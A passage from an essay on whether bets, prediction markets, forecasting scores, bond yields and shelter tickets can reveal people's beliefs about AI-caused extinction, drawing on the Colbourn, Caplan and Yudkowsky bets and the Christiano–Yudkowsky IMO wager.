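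The optimist's own probability of doom also drops out of the calculation. If doom comes, a dollar left invested is as useless as a dollar lent, so the optimist need only compare what they get if the world survives, which is either (1 + *r*)^*T* from investing or *k* times the chance that the pessimist repays. Lending is better when that chance exceeds (1 + *r*)^*T* / *k*. Grilo arrived at 60% this way, without using his very low estimate of extinction risk. Someone who put the chance of doom by 2028 at 50% would need the same 60%, provided they would otherwise have left the money invested. If they would otherwise have spent it on a holiday, the chance of doom matters again, because they would have enjoyed the holiday before any doom came. One person who offered to bet against Colbourn on similar terms introduced themselves as concerned about AI.

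Two people with identical beliefs could thus sign this contract if one wanted cash now and the other had savings to lend. The economist Robin Hanson made a similar objection to Yudkowsky's 2007 design. He argued that such bets would only reveal interest rates, which combine how much people prefer having things sooner with how likely they think the debt is to fall due. Separating the two is very hard. Yudkowsky added a note to his post crediting Hanson with showing why the idea wouldn't work, but ten years later he took Caplan's $100.

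### When money changes its value

Economists call the general problem state-dependent utility: the value of money to someone depends on which outcome occurs. Bets identify a person's beliefs only if a dollar is worth the same to them in every outcome, or if the observer knows how its worth differs. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli 2015) discusses a famous case from decision theory. Mrs. Smith needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. She wants an honest opinion of her chances from her husband, a surgeon, so she asks a decision theorist to infer it from the bets he is willing to make.

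Suppose he thinks success and failure are equally likely, and that if she died he would carry on but enjoy everything half as much. A dollar paid after a failed operation is then worth half as much to him as a dollar paid after a successful one, so he will bet like a man who gives success a probability of two thirds. The theorist could not detect this from his choices, because they satisfy every consistency condition in the standard theory of Leonard Savage, which builds on Ramsey and de Finetti. Few authors acknowledge the full extent of this problem. Baccelli cites a 1990 paper by Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane as an exception.

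If instead Mr. Smith would be too devastated to care about any sum of money, he will pay nothing for a ticket that pays out on his wife's death. The theorist infers that he thinks her death impossible. Baccelli separates two reasons for ignoring an event in this way, both of which lead to the same bets: a person may be sure it won't happen, or may not care what they receive if it does. Doom puts everyone in Mr. Smith's position, so a direct bet on it can't be used to distinguish someone who puts its probability at 90% from someone who puts it at zero.

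In a prepaid bet, people trade money now against money later in a world that has survived, so no one has to value money after doom. But the rate at which a person would make that trade is private. If *m* is the number of dollars on the due date, given survival, that a pessimist finds as good as one dollar today, the break-even probability becomes 1 − *m*/*k*. The earlier formula is the special case in which *m* equals what the market pays.

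Colbourn's *m* is probably far from the market's. In a message that Grilo quotes in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, he said that $10,000 given to PauseAI in 2024 would do much more good than $19,000 given at the end of 2027. If he was assuming that the world survives, his *m* is above 1.9 and his break-even probability is below 5%. If he had already allowed for the chance of doom, the comparison includes his probability of doom, which can't be separated out. He also expected his investments to more than triple, and someone who expects that should be happy to borrow at 21% a year even if they think doom is impossible. Stein-Perlman called this "betting on high rates of returns to capital, not really on doom."

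Edi Karni and David Schmeidler devised a partial remedy. They would ask Mr. Smith to rank imaginary lotteries over combined outcomes, such as "the operation has succeeded and you have $50," with the probabilities fixed in advance. His own forecast plays no part in his answers, so they show only how much he values money in each outcome, and the theorist can then divide that value out of his real bets. The method works for the husband who enjoys life half as much. For the devastated husband, it can establish that he ignores the event because he wouldn't care about the money, but his probability remains unknown, and the same problem arises with doom. As Baccelli points out, the method also relies on preferences that no actual choice could express, since nobody chooses between holding one set of beliefs and another. Starting with a questionnaire about imaginary worlds also gives up much of the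 appeal of betting, which was that it replaced talk with action.

Another difficulty is that the bettor may be able to influence the outcome. Baccelli gives the example of an archer who stands to win $100 for missing a target and can miss on purpose. €10,000 is unlikely to save the world, but Colbourn took it to make doom less likely, even though he has to pay if doom doesn't happen. One of Grilo's readers saw a smaller effect on the other side, where someone who has bet against doom gains a reason to want AI slowed down.

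Some pessimists expect money to lose its value to them well before anyone dies. In *How can I bet on short timelines?*, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that a "point of no return", roughly the moment after which nobody can prevent the catastrophe, would come by 2030. Money is useful to him only until then. Suppose the point of no return came in 2028 and extinction in 2035. He would still have to repay a debt due in 2030, but with money he had little use for. His break-even probability therefore concerns the chance of passing the point of no return before the due date. An observer who took it for the chance of extinction by that date would think he expects extinction sooner than he does.

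A reader asked Kokotajlo whether he would still want money for himself and his family if the decline after that point was slow. He answered that he would probably get by. Most people would surely value money as long as they could buy something with it, so his version of the argument applies mainly to people who want money to prevent doom.

He rejected prepaid bets anyway, because loans were cheaper. When someone suggested that he take $100 and return $1,000 in 2035, he replied that a low-interest loan would cost him about $130 by then. He already had enough money for his research. He lacked knowledge of what to do and capable people to help do it, and he didn't think he could buy either. He proposed a bet in labor instead, in which people who expected AGI later would act as if he were right for five years, and afterwards he would act as if they were right. This gives the pessimist help while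 it is useful, and both sides exchange something closer to what they value. But it would be hard to measure whether each side had kept its promise, and even harder to enforce it.

### Why pessimists don't borrow heavily

A pessimist's best excuse for not betting with Caplan is that borrowing is better, but then a sincere pessimist ought at least to be borrowing. Caplan made this challenge when he announced the 2026 bet. He had never met a pessimist who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy their last years, and he thought that those who took their own view seriously obviously would.

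The most practical reply is that lenders won't cooperate. Someone suggested that Colbourn take out a home equity loan instead of betting, but no bank would lend to him without a steady income. Andy Jones, replying to Kokotajlo, attributed the difficulty to leverage. Most lenders will lend an individual only slightly more than the value of their collateral, because they can't easily tell a borrower with a theory about the future from any other gambler. Consumer loans also usually require monthly payments from the start, so a pessimist with a five-year loan would be repaying it throughout the years they wanted to enjoy.

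Stein-Perlman recommended that people with investments borrow against them. Someone with €20,000 in shares could sell them, put €10,000 into a fund at two-to-one leverage, and spend the other €10,000. They would still have €20,000 invested in shares, half of it borrowed. Colbourn objected that a 50% fall in the market would bring a margin call, in which the lender demands more collateral and sells the existing collateral if the borrower can't provide it. In this example, a fall of that size would wipe out the investor's remaining €10,000. This risk comes on top of the interest and doesn't depend on doom. A pessimist who expects AI to cause turmoil before extinction might rate it higher than most investors do.

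A pessimist may also have moral reasons not to borrow. In 2007 Yudkowsky said he wouldn't be comfortable taking out a loan in the expectation that some transformation of the world would cancel the debt, unless the lender understood this too. One of his readers disagreed, arguing that a bank that privately forecast deflation wouldn't warn its mortgage customers. Both positions are tenable when the borrower could repay if wrong. Borrowing with no means to repay is harder to defend, and a pessimist who won't do it can borrow only what they could repay if the world survives. This rules out most of the massive borrowing Caplan has in mind.

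Spending money earlier also does little for someone who expects doom. A person with $5 million to last fifty years can spend $100,000 a year, ignoring interest. Suppose each doubling of yearly spending adds the same amount to their well-being, a common approximation in economics, and they learn that there is a 50% chance of doom in five years. Their best plan is to spend about $182,000 a year until then and $91,000 a year afterward if they survive. Compared with ignoring the news, this benefits them only as much as a 3% rise in spending would. If they spent $550,000 a year for the first five years, they would be worse off than if they had changed nothing. In practice they would also have to pay interest, so a person with a 50% chance of doom could reasonably not bother to move their spending forward.

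At 90%, though, the same calculation gives a best plan of about $526,000 a year for five years and $53,000 afterwards, which is worth as much as a 77% rise. Caplan has a point here, because it is odd for someone to say that doom is 90% likely within five years, care mostly about their own remaining life, and still live exactly as before. But few people meet all of those conditions. Someone who thinks doom is 90% likely eventually, but doesn't know whether it will come in five years or thirty, has to keep enough money for the longer period, and no lender will wait until an unknown date to be repaid.

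Saving would be a fairer test of belief than borrowing, because people can spend their savings without finding a lender or breaking a promise. Continuing to pay into a pension seems inconsistent with a very confident forecast of doom very soon. But a pessimist might do so because they have better uses for their attention than changing their finances, or because they don't enjoy expensive things.

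Pessimists who want to reduce the risk would spend the money on that rather than on enjoying their final years. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, who study what interest rates imply about forecasts of AI, suggest that people who think markets are wrong about its arrival can borrow cheaply and fund safety work. Jones suggested asking a charitable fund instead. A grant needn't be repaid even if the world survives, so a pessimist with a convincing plan should prefer it to any loan, and one who can't convince a fund probably needs a better plan. This partly explains why people who work full time on AI risk aren't deep in debt.

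Colbourn comes close to the person Caplan says he has never met. By 2024 he had a loan secured on cryptocurrency, and he has since taken money from Grilo, bruce and Caplan. But he spent Grilo's and bruce's money on campaigning rather than on enjoying himself.

### Betting for other reasons

Stein-Perlman thought Colbourn had made a bad bet whatever he believed about AI, and another reader wrote that "no beliefs make this rational for Greg." By Stein-Perlman's estimate, Colbourn could have borrowed €10,000 at a high interest rate, given it to PauseAI, and repaid about €15,000 after four years instead of €20,000 plus inflation. Colbourn said his cryptocurrency loans cost 10%, and at that rate he would owe about €14,200 after 3.67 years. He feared the rate might exceed 15%, but even at 15% he would owe €16,700.

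Colbourn agreed that the loan might be somewhat cheaper but said that his main motive was signalling. He wanted to show how serious he was and to get people who were sure that AI posed no near-term danger to risk something too. He would count it as a win if the attention led even one more person to take near-term doom as seriously as he did. He also wanted the sum to be large, since Caplan and Yudkowsky had already made a small bet and another would attract little notice. The bet cost him roughly €3,000 to €6,000 more than a loan, due only if the world survives, and brought publicity that a loan wouldn't have, which may be a reasonable price for a campaigner. One reader took the length of the comment thread as evidence that the signalling was working.

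Another reader thought it slightly bad for people to make bets that lose money on average, present them as statements of belief, and hope to make up the loss in publicity for their cause. Their more extreme example was the technology investor Balaji Srinivasan, who publicly bet in 2023 that Bitcoin would reach $1 million within 90 days and then conceded. The worry is that if enough people bet for attention, nobody can use bets to find out what people believe. Colbourn denied that his bet lost money on average, because he saw an even chance of never having to repay and hoped his investments would do well.

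Colbourn's bet still carries some information about his beliefs, because it costs less to someone who holds them. By the spender's formula with a 5% return, a campaigner who privately put doom by the end of 2027 at 1% would expect to lose about €7,800 on Grilo's terms, while one who put it at 50% would expect to gain about €2,000. Few people would give up €7,800 to support a claim they thought false, so the bet is decent evidence that Colbourn was sincere. It is much worse evidence of whether his probability was 20%, 50% or 90%, which is what the odds of a bet are supposed to show.

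The optimists had their own reasons for betting. Grilo had given 78% of his past donations to a fund that mainly supports AI safety, but he had since come to prefer animal welfare and arranged the bet to raise more money for it. Allowing for a 10% shortfall in repayment, he expected about $8,700 in extra donations, which he estimated would improve 71,500 chicken-years of life. He left out what the €10,000 would have earned in the stock market, which would reduce the gain by about a quarter. A lender who wants to raise money for charity needs only a borrower who will repay at 21% interest.

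Caplan bets partly because he is known for betting. He has taken an oath to bet on his statements when challenged, or else refine or retract them. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, describes an unbroken winning streak of nearly two decades and has built a series of questions around his bets. The $100 matters little compared with that record. Betting against the end of the world is also unusually safe for his reputation, since he can lose only if nobody is left to know about it.

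For Yudkowsky, by contrast, the publicity helps first and could hurt later. The 2017 bet drew attention to his warning while he thought attention could still help. If people are alive on 1 January 2030, the headline will be that a famous pessimist lost, even if he thought doom would probably come in the 2030s. Someone who expected that headline to damage the cause could refuse Caplan's terms while believing that doom was more likely than not. Someone who valued the early attention could accept them while putting the chance of doom by 2030 at only a few percent.

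## Prediction markets and financial prices as substitutes for personal bets

A prediction market avoids some of the complications of a bet between two people. Most traders are strangers, so nobody has to judge whether Colbourn will pay, and few are betting to publicize a cause. The usual contract, like de Finetti's ticket, pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. People therefore read a price of 30 cents as a 30% probability, but prices can't be read this way for extinction.

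### A share nobody can redeem

Suppose that in December 2026 a share that pays $1 if AI kills everyone by the end of 2030 trades at 7 cents. A trader can buy this "yes" share, or buy a "no" share for 93 cents, which pays $1 if humanity survives. (Selling "yes" amounts to the same thing as buying "no".)

| | Humanity survives | Doom |
|---|---|---|
| Buy "yes" at 7 cents | Lose 7 cents | Win $1 that nobody can collect |
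| Buy "no" at 93 cents | Gain 7 cents | Lose 93 cents that had become worthless anyway |

A trader who buys a "yes" share on doom at 7 cents and holds it to the end loses 7 cents in every world where they still have a use for money, even if they put doom at 30% and would normally value the share at 30 cents. As *Probability of AI-caused disaster* puts it, you can never win by betting yes on whether humanity will be wiped out. The same trader would gain 7 cents from a "no" share in every world where money matters, whether they put doom at 1% or 90%. If traders cared only about profit and could wait at no cost, they would sell "yes" until its price was close to zero.

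In practice, waiting costs them the interest they could earn elsewhere. The "no" share, bought at 93 cents, earns 7 cents over four years, or about 1.8% a year, while 93 cents invested at 5% would grow to $1.13. A trader with that alternative would pay at most 82 cents for "no", so they would have no reason to correct a "yes" price anywhere up to 18 cents. If the contract ran to the end of 2100, they would pay less than 3 cents for "no", and almost any "yes" price could persist. An exchange that paid interest on open positions would narrow this range, but only by pushing the price closer to zero.

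Someone could still buy "yes" at 7 cents and sell it at 12 after some frightening news. *Bets on an Extreme Future* suggests using such trades to calibrate estimates of extreme events. People would bet on how others will bet later, on the assumption that people closer to the event will know better. But each buyer can profit only by selling to a later buyer, and the last one is left with a share that can't pay. The price then depends on what traders expect other traders to believe. In *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform*, Scrooge McDuck concludes that such questions on Manifold, a play-money betting site, "trade more like opinion polls."

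Manifold has at times given traders automatic interest-free loans against their bets. A loan lets traders use their stake elsewhere while they wait, so more people can afford to hold "no" for years. It also lets someone who is sure of doom by 2030 bet on questions that close later, because they expect never to repay. But a "yes" bet still can't pay off after extinction, so the loans lower the price without making it more accurate.

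A question's creator can also cancel it by resolving it as "not applicable", which returns the stakes. If traders see an even chance of cancellation, their expected gain from holding "no" to the end falls from 7 cents to 3.5, so they have even less reason to correct the price. Cancellation can also change what the price measures. The creator of one Manifold question that depends on Yudkowsky's verdict in 2030 promised to cancel it if Yudkowsky died. Its price therefore applies only to worlds in which Yudkowsky is alive, which excludes the ones he is worried about.

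An undated listing by Dillard, in *Manifold Creator*, puts the price of "Will AI wipe out humanity before the year 2100" at 14%, with 814 traders. Another Manifold question, which begins *If humanity survives to 2100, what will experts believe was the correct* level of risk, is meant to pay out if humanity survives. Its creator promises to poll experts in 2100 about what probability people in 2023 should have given to AI making humanity extinct, or worse off than extinct, before 2075. It stood at 38% on very little trading. If both prices were probabilities of roughly the same event, the price for 2100 should be higher than the price for 2075, but it is lower. The poll also depends on experts who will know that humanity survived, and one trader has asked what happens if the creator is dead by then. Many of the other questions collected in *AI Doom Markets* also have few traders, including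 one on whether an AI that wiped out humanity would resolve the applicable markets correctly.

In the United States, the regulator could also try to block a real-money version. Americans can already bet on some catastrophes. Pietruska's *Catastrophe markets* describes contracts on hurricanes and earthquakes at two online exchanges, Kalshi and Polymarket. The Commodity Exchange Act lets the Commodity Futures Trading Commission prohibit contracts it finds contrary to the public interest if they involve terrorism, assassination, war, gaming, or anything illegal under state or federal law. That list doesn't include natural disasters or extinction, but it could still cover a contract on AI killing everyone, because mass killing is illegal and some versions of doom involve a war. The law therefore doesn't clearly forbid an extinction contract, but it gives the commission grounds to try to stop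 one.

### Points that only survivors receive

Forecasters on Metaculus don't stake money, but scoring them raises the same problem. Under a common rule, the Brier score, someone who gives an event a probability *f* gets a penalty of (1 − *f*)² if it happens and *f*² if it doesn't. If they actually believe the probability is *p*, they expect a penalty of

*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*²,

which is lowest when *f* = *p*. Honesty is therefore the best policy. But after extinction nobody hands out the first penalty, which leaves only (1 − *p*)*f*². That is lowest at *f* = 0, whatever the forecaster believes.

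Someone who reports a 20% chance of doom gets a penalty of 0.04 if humanity survives, and someone who reports zero gets none. People can only check the scores if humanity survives, so they will find that the second forecaster did better even if the true risk was 50%. Points on Metaculus matter little, so many forecasters probably give their honest opinion anyway. Their forecasts are then as useful as a survey of people who take forecasting seriously, but competition for points hasn't made them more accurate.

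*Futarchy, xrisks and near misses* argues that people are very irrational about existential risks and that markets can do little to correct this, which it considers a bigger problem than the inability to collect. In an ordinary market, people who keep misjudging risks lose money to those who judge them better. In a market on extinction, only those who overestimate the risk ever lose money, so years of trading would favor optimists whether or not their optimism was justified. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, likewise consider ordinary forecasting tournaments badly suited to existential risk, because feedback is slow and good proxies for distant outcomes are hard to find.

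### Rewarding agreement with other forecasters

One proposed supplement is reciprocal scoring, which can score forecasts without waiting to see whether the event happens. An organizer recruits people with strong forecasting records, divides them into two teams that can't communicate, and pays each person according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains the idea in terms of a Schelling point, an answer people settle on when they are trying to match each other without talking. If everyone expects the others to aim for accuracy, the best way to match them is to forecast as accurately as possible.

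Forecasters could also match on other answers. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, imagine three forecasters who must estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They can guess zero with no effort, find a figure of 100 million with a quick search, or do serious modeling and arrive at 500 million. If they win a prize only when all three agree, no one has a reason to switch alone once they all give the same answer, whichever of the three it is. But if two of them know that the third always does the serious modeling, and that anyone who does it will reach the same answer, they have to do it too, provided the prize is worth the effort.

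To test the method, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people ten questions about topics such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices, all of which would have answers within a month. They randomly split the participants into three groups and offered the first prizes for accuracy, the second prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters (people who did exceptionally well in earlier tournaments funded by the US government), and the third prizes by lottery. The median standardized error score, where lower is better, was −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the matching group and −0.34 for the lottery group. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of forecasts, the matching group did slightly worse than the accuracy group, at −0.51 against −0.61.

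This is good evidence that people work about as hard, and do about as well, when trying to match skilled forecasters as when trying to predict actual outcomes. But the superforecasters in the study were competing for accuracy prizes on questions with answers. On extinction, both teams would have only each other's forecasts to match. In a second study, two teams of a dozen strong forecasters predicted each other's estimates of US deaths from COVID-19 under various policies. Their estimates converged, and Karger and colleagues argue that the resulting policy ranking holds up well in hindsight. That is encouraging for policy questions, but nobody can check an estimate of doom in hindsight the same way.

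The harder problem is a forecaster who thinks the others are wrong. In Karger and colleagues' model, people care both about the truth and about the prize, so they report a weighted average of their own estimate and what they expect the others to say. Take a pessimist who puts doom at 80%, expects the other team's median to be 1%, and gives the prize three times as much weight as the truth. They would report

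(80% + 3 × 1%) / 4 ≈ 21%,

and with a large enough prize they would report almost 1%. The model avoids this by assuming that everyone gets unbiased information, so each person expects the others to agree with them on average. Yudkowsky plainly expects no such thing.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock have an answer for someone with private information, such as an article in an obscure language. If each of the 50 people on the other team independently has a 10% chance of finding it, there is only a 0.5% chance (0.9^50) that they all miss it. This works for facts that others haven't come across, but most people in the dispute over AI doom have read the same arguments and disagree about whether they are any good. Reciprocal scoring could therefore show what careful forecasters expect other careful forecasters to conclude. That is useful, especially if it comes with their reasons, but it gives a pessimist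 who thinks the consensus is mistaken little reason to change their mind. Karger and colleagues accept that the gains may be modest and limited to forecasts one to five years ahead, though they think even that could save many lives in expectation.

### Reading beliefs from interest rates

Government bonds have two advantages over a contract on extinction: investors already hold trillions of dollars' worth of them, and their prices should respond to expectations of doom long before it arrives. Chow and colleagues start from a standard relation in economics,

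*r* = *ρ* + *σg*.

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is how heavily people discount the future (partly because they might die), *g* is the growth rate, and *σ* is how much people dislike having less to spend in some years than in others. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer soon or to be dead, so they lend less and interest rates rise.

With *σ* = 1 and *ρ* = 1%, growth of 2% a year gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. A 5% yearly chance of extinction raises *ρ* and adds roughly five percentage points to the real rate, the same increase that five points of extra growth would produce.

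In their 2023 post, Chow and colleagues applied these ideas in a model of the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. They used published forecasts that gave it a yearly probability of 2% until 2030, rising to 4% by the late 2030s. The model assumes that when it arrives, there is a 15% chance that humanity dies out and an 85% chance that growth jumps to 30% a year. Under these assumptions, the 30-year real interest rate is 5.9%, compared with 2.8% if transformative AI never comes. A 50% chance of it by 2032 would raise the rate by 6.5 percentage points. The actual US rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%, so Chow and colleagues concluded that investors thought transformative AI was very unlikely within ten years.

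The model is much less useful as evidence about doom specifically. When Chow and colleagues raised the chance that transformative AI kills everyone from 0% to 100%, the predicted interest rate rose only from 5.8% to 6.3%. A high rate would therefore suggest that investors expect either extinction or much faster growth, but it wouldn't show which. A low rate is evidence against either happening soon, but it doesn't indicate how hard alignment is. Share prices are also ambiguous. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) point out in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that doom should lower share prices, while faster growth could raise or lower them because it increases both future profits and the rate at which investors discount them.

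The historical support is also uneven. Chow and colleagues found that higher real rates have tended to precede faster growth in the US, Britain, Australia and Canada, but they found essentially no research on real rates and extinction risk. They relied instead on studies of individuals, such as one showing that people in Malawi saved more and invested more in education after a new AIDS treatment raised their life expectancy. Expecting extinction would plausibly have the opposite effect on everyone at once, but nobody has observed this.

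Several readers objected that most bond traders have probably never thought about whether AI will kill them. A price can only reflect a judgment that somebody with enough money has made, and one reader recalled how slowly stocks reacted to COVID-19 in early 2020. The usual reply is that investors could profit from a mistake this large. Chow and colleagues estimated that investors who correctly bet on a three-percentage-point rise in long-term rates would gain about $1 trillion from US government bonds alone. The same rise would reduce the value of a fund that holds very long-term bonds by about 60%, and short sellers would gain accordingly.

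But a trader makes that profit only if other investors change their minds while there is still time to spend it. A trader who expects rates to stay low until the day an AI kills everyone gains nothing by betting that they will rise, and one who expects a warning period might have to close the position at a loss before the warning comes. Chow and colleagues reply that this excuse requires both a very sudden takeover and investors who are very slow to notice what is coming. That is fair, though Yudkowsky has long argued for something like a very sudden takeover. A pessimist could also borrow and spend now, which doesn't depend on other investors changing their minds, but few individuals can borrow enough to move an economy's interest rate.

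By the end of March 2026, the US 30-year real rate had risen to 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years. Interviewed in *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (Beckworth, 2026), Halperin still saw no sign that investors expected 30% growth soon. If AI had caused the whole increase since the end of 2022, the increase would match what the 2023 model predicts for about a 20% chance of transformative AI within two decades. But Halperin attributes most of the increase since the pandemic to monetary policy and the fight against inflation, and says technology companies' borrowing to build data centers is probably raising rates too.

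*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examined short-term movements in US bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields should have risen if the releases made investors expect either fast growth or doom. Instead, they fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was concentrated around the 17 releases when the median Metaculus forecast for general AI moved to an earlier date. There was no statistically significant change around the other 13.

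In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, the average release lowered investors' expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly probability they assigned to an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. An extreme outcome means either extinction or such abundance that money stops mattering. Over 30 releases, the second figure adds up to 2.93 points. To lower the probability by that much, investors must have started with an estimate of about 3% a year or higher, which is hard to reconcile with the low interest rates of 2022. Andrews and Farboodi themselves consider the model's assumptions implausible.

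They also devised a test that cancels out the effect of extinction risk. An ordinary government bond and an inflation-protected one maturing on the same day would both be worthless after extinction, so a change in the probability of extinction alone should move both prices by the same proportion and leave their ratio unchanged. For bonds with nine or more years to maturity, the ratio did change around model releases. Something besides the probability of extinction must have changed, possibly expectations of inflation.

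Economists have since proposed several ways good news about AI could lower yields. In Caleb Maresca's model, which Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) excerpts, the interest rate on safe assets falls to nearly zero even as growth rises from 2% to 11%. One mechanism is that the gains go to shareholders, while the people who buy safe bonds expect to be poorer. The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* also disputes that the falls in yields are bad news for growth. The Two Cents argues elsewhere that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that long-term yields moved in opposite directions after releases of closed models and of open ones, which anyone can download and modify. Investors do seem to react to AI news, but their reaction has too many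 possible explanations for anyone to recover a probability of doom from it.

### Tickets to a shelter

Robin Hanson tried to solve the redemption problem by having people trade something they would want in a catastrophe. In *Refuge Markets*, on Overcoming Bias, he imagines a shelter in a mine, stocked with years of food and continuously occupied by 80 people. Fifty are experts in hunting and gathering, farming, or running the shelter, and thirty are amateurs. A ticket gives its holder one of the amateur places for a set period, and the organizers auction tickets years in advance so that people can trade them. Some tickets would be valid only under a condition, for example if the US and Russia had just broken off diplomatic relations. A rise in the price of that ticket could mean that traders thought a break more likely or more dangerous.

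To separate these, Hanson would also sell tickets to an ordinary resort for the same dates and under the same conditions. Both tickets rise in price if a diplomatic break becomes more likely, but only the shelter ticket does if war after the break becomes more likely. Overcoming Bias' *Compare Refuge, Resort* uses the same comparison to correct roughly for interest rates and general wealth. The comparison can't correct for the risk that the ticket holder arrives too late or that the shelter's administrators turn them away. One of Hanson's readers expected people in power to confiscate the tickets.

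What someone would pay for safety, over and above the value of a stay underground, is roughly

(chance of disaster) × (how much the shelter improves their chance of survival) × (value of surviving).

The middle term could be large for a nuclear war or a pandemic, but it is close to zero for the kind of doom Yudkowsky expects, because an AI able to kill everyone on the surface could presumably also reach 80 people in a mine. A trader who was 90% sure of this doom would pay hardly more for the ticket than one who thought it impossible. *Bets on an Extreme Future* adds that the holder must have time to reach the mine, which a sudden attack might not allow.

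The tickets could still help with AI catastrophes that leave survivors, such as a pandemic someone engineered with an AI's help. Their price would rise with the danger of any pandemic, though, so traders would need separate tickets valid only if AI had been involved. Somebody would then have to decide during the catastrophe whether AI had been involved, before letting the holders in.

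## Agreeing on the wording and the judge

People who want to bet on a disagreement have to narrow it in stages. They draw a claim from each side's view of how the future will go, find an event on which the claims differ, write down what will count as that event, and agree on who decides. Each stage can leave out part of the disagreement, so the final bet may have little to do with the original dispute. The best-documented case is the bet between Yudkowsky and Christiano on when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students. Most of the negotiation is public, and unlike the bets on doom, this bet has an outcome.

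### From two worldviews to one contest

In November 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky were arguing about how AI would develop. Christiano expected fairly smooth progress, with large economic effects before AI became dangerous. Yudkowsky thought sudden jumps were more likely and particular events were hard to foresee. They searched at length for questions they would answer differently and found only a few, including one about theorem proving. Yudkowsky said he wouldn't be surprised by shocking headlines in 2023, followed in 2024 by an AI meeting the IMO Grand Challenge, which requires winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano put the chance of that at about 1%, then 2%, and gave less than 4% for the end of 2025. When a reader mentioned that Metaculus forecasters gave about an 8% chance of an AI meeting the challenge by 2025, Yudkowsky said his own probability was at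 least twice that.

Christiano then looked at ten past contests. Each contest has six problems worth 7 points each, and the cutoff for gold depends on how well that year's students do. Christiano had competed in 2008 but had forgotten how often solving four problems was enough for gold. He decided that a very impressive theorem prover would probably have missed gold in four of the ten years and had an outside chance in another four. He could imagine it winning gold in the other two. So he raised his probability of a gold to 8%, and kept 4% for the harder feat of solving a contest's hardest problem.

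The gap between Christiano and Yudkowsky shrank from a factor of at least four to a factor of two because Christiano reread some old exams, not because anything had changed in AI that week. He later wrote, in a comment on the Manifold market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, that his revision was "not really about AI forecasting." He thought that he had overestimated the difficulty of tasks in his own field, and that Yudkowsky had naturally picked the number he disagreed with most.

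In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) set out the final predictions that February and explained in advance what he would learn from a gold medal. He called the question mostly "a brute test of a particular intuition" about a field he had never worked in. Theorem proving had almost no trend to extrapolate. Few people had invested in it, and it had little economic value, so a surprise there wouldn't test his view that progress is continuous in crowded, well-funded areas. He and Yudkowsky also seemed optimistic about similar methods.

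Yet he also expected to change his mind if an AI won. His probability of transformative AI by 2040 might rise from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a hard takeoff, in which AI passes human abilities abruptly, from 30% to 50%. In odds, those are moves from 1:3 to 2:3 and from 3:7 to 1:1, so he was treating a gold medal as roughly twice as likely if powerful AI was coming early, or abruptly, as if it wasn't. This seems slightly inconsistent with his other remarks, because a result that hardly affects the reasons for expecting smooth progress would raise his estimate of abrupt progress by twenty percentage points.

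### What a correct guess is worth

The two men staked credit instead of money, and Christiano measured it in bits. Whoever gave the higher probability to what actually happened gains the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

- if an AI wins gold, Yudkowsky gains log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1 bit;
- if none does, Christiano gains log₂(0.92/0.84) ≈ 0.13 bit.

One bit is a factor of two, so an observer who initially trusted both men equally would give Yudkowsky twice Christiano's weight after a gold. Without a gold, Christiano would get only about 1.1 times Yudkowsky's weight, because both had given that outcome similarly high probabilities. A reader of Christiano's post translated this into Manifold's play money. If each man starts with 1,000 and Christiano risks 333 against Yudkowsky's 37, a gold leaves Yudkowsky with 1,333 and Christiano with 667. Otherwise, Christiano finishes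 with 1,037 and Yudkowsky with 963.

Neither could expect to gain much. Yudkowsky's average gain was 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13, or about 0.05 bit, by his own numbers, and Christiano's was about 0.04 by his. They would have needed about twenty independent questions like this one for Yudkowsky to expect to finish one bit ahead. Christiano admitted that such updates were "slow going" and wished for a bigger portfolio.

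Even one bit of evidence may be too much to take from the bet. A reader objected that neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky had spent much effort on the question, and said a win for Yudkowsky should shift observers' odds by a factor of about 1.05, not 2. Christiano largely agreed and moved the doubling into a footnote. He said the bet compared a few hours of his thinking with a few hours of Yudkowsky's, while observers want to know whose model of AI is right.

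The scoring also needs exact numbers, and Yudkowsky had said only "at least 16%". If he had meant 40%, a gold would have earned him 2.3 bits, and no gold would have earned Christiano 0.6 bits. Christiano suspected that Yudkowsky would want credit for more than a factor of two if he won, and asked him to name a higher figure beforehand, so that he would also lose more if he was wrong. After emailing him, Christiano treated the prediction as a flat 16%.

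### Writing the criteria

The IMO Grand Challenge required developers to release their AI as open source before the contest. Neither Yudkowsky nor Christiano cared about that, so both dropped it, but they replaced it with different conditions. Yudkowsky said he would stand by his probability for "the technical capability existing by end of 2025," as shown on past problems the AI had not trained on. Christiano's probability was for an AI "built before the IMO" winning gold in one of the contests from 2022 to 2025.

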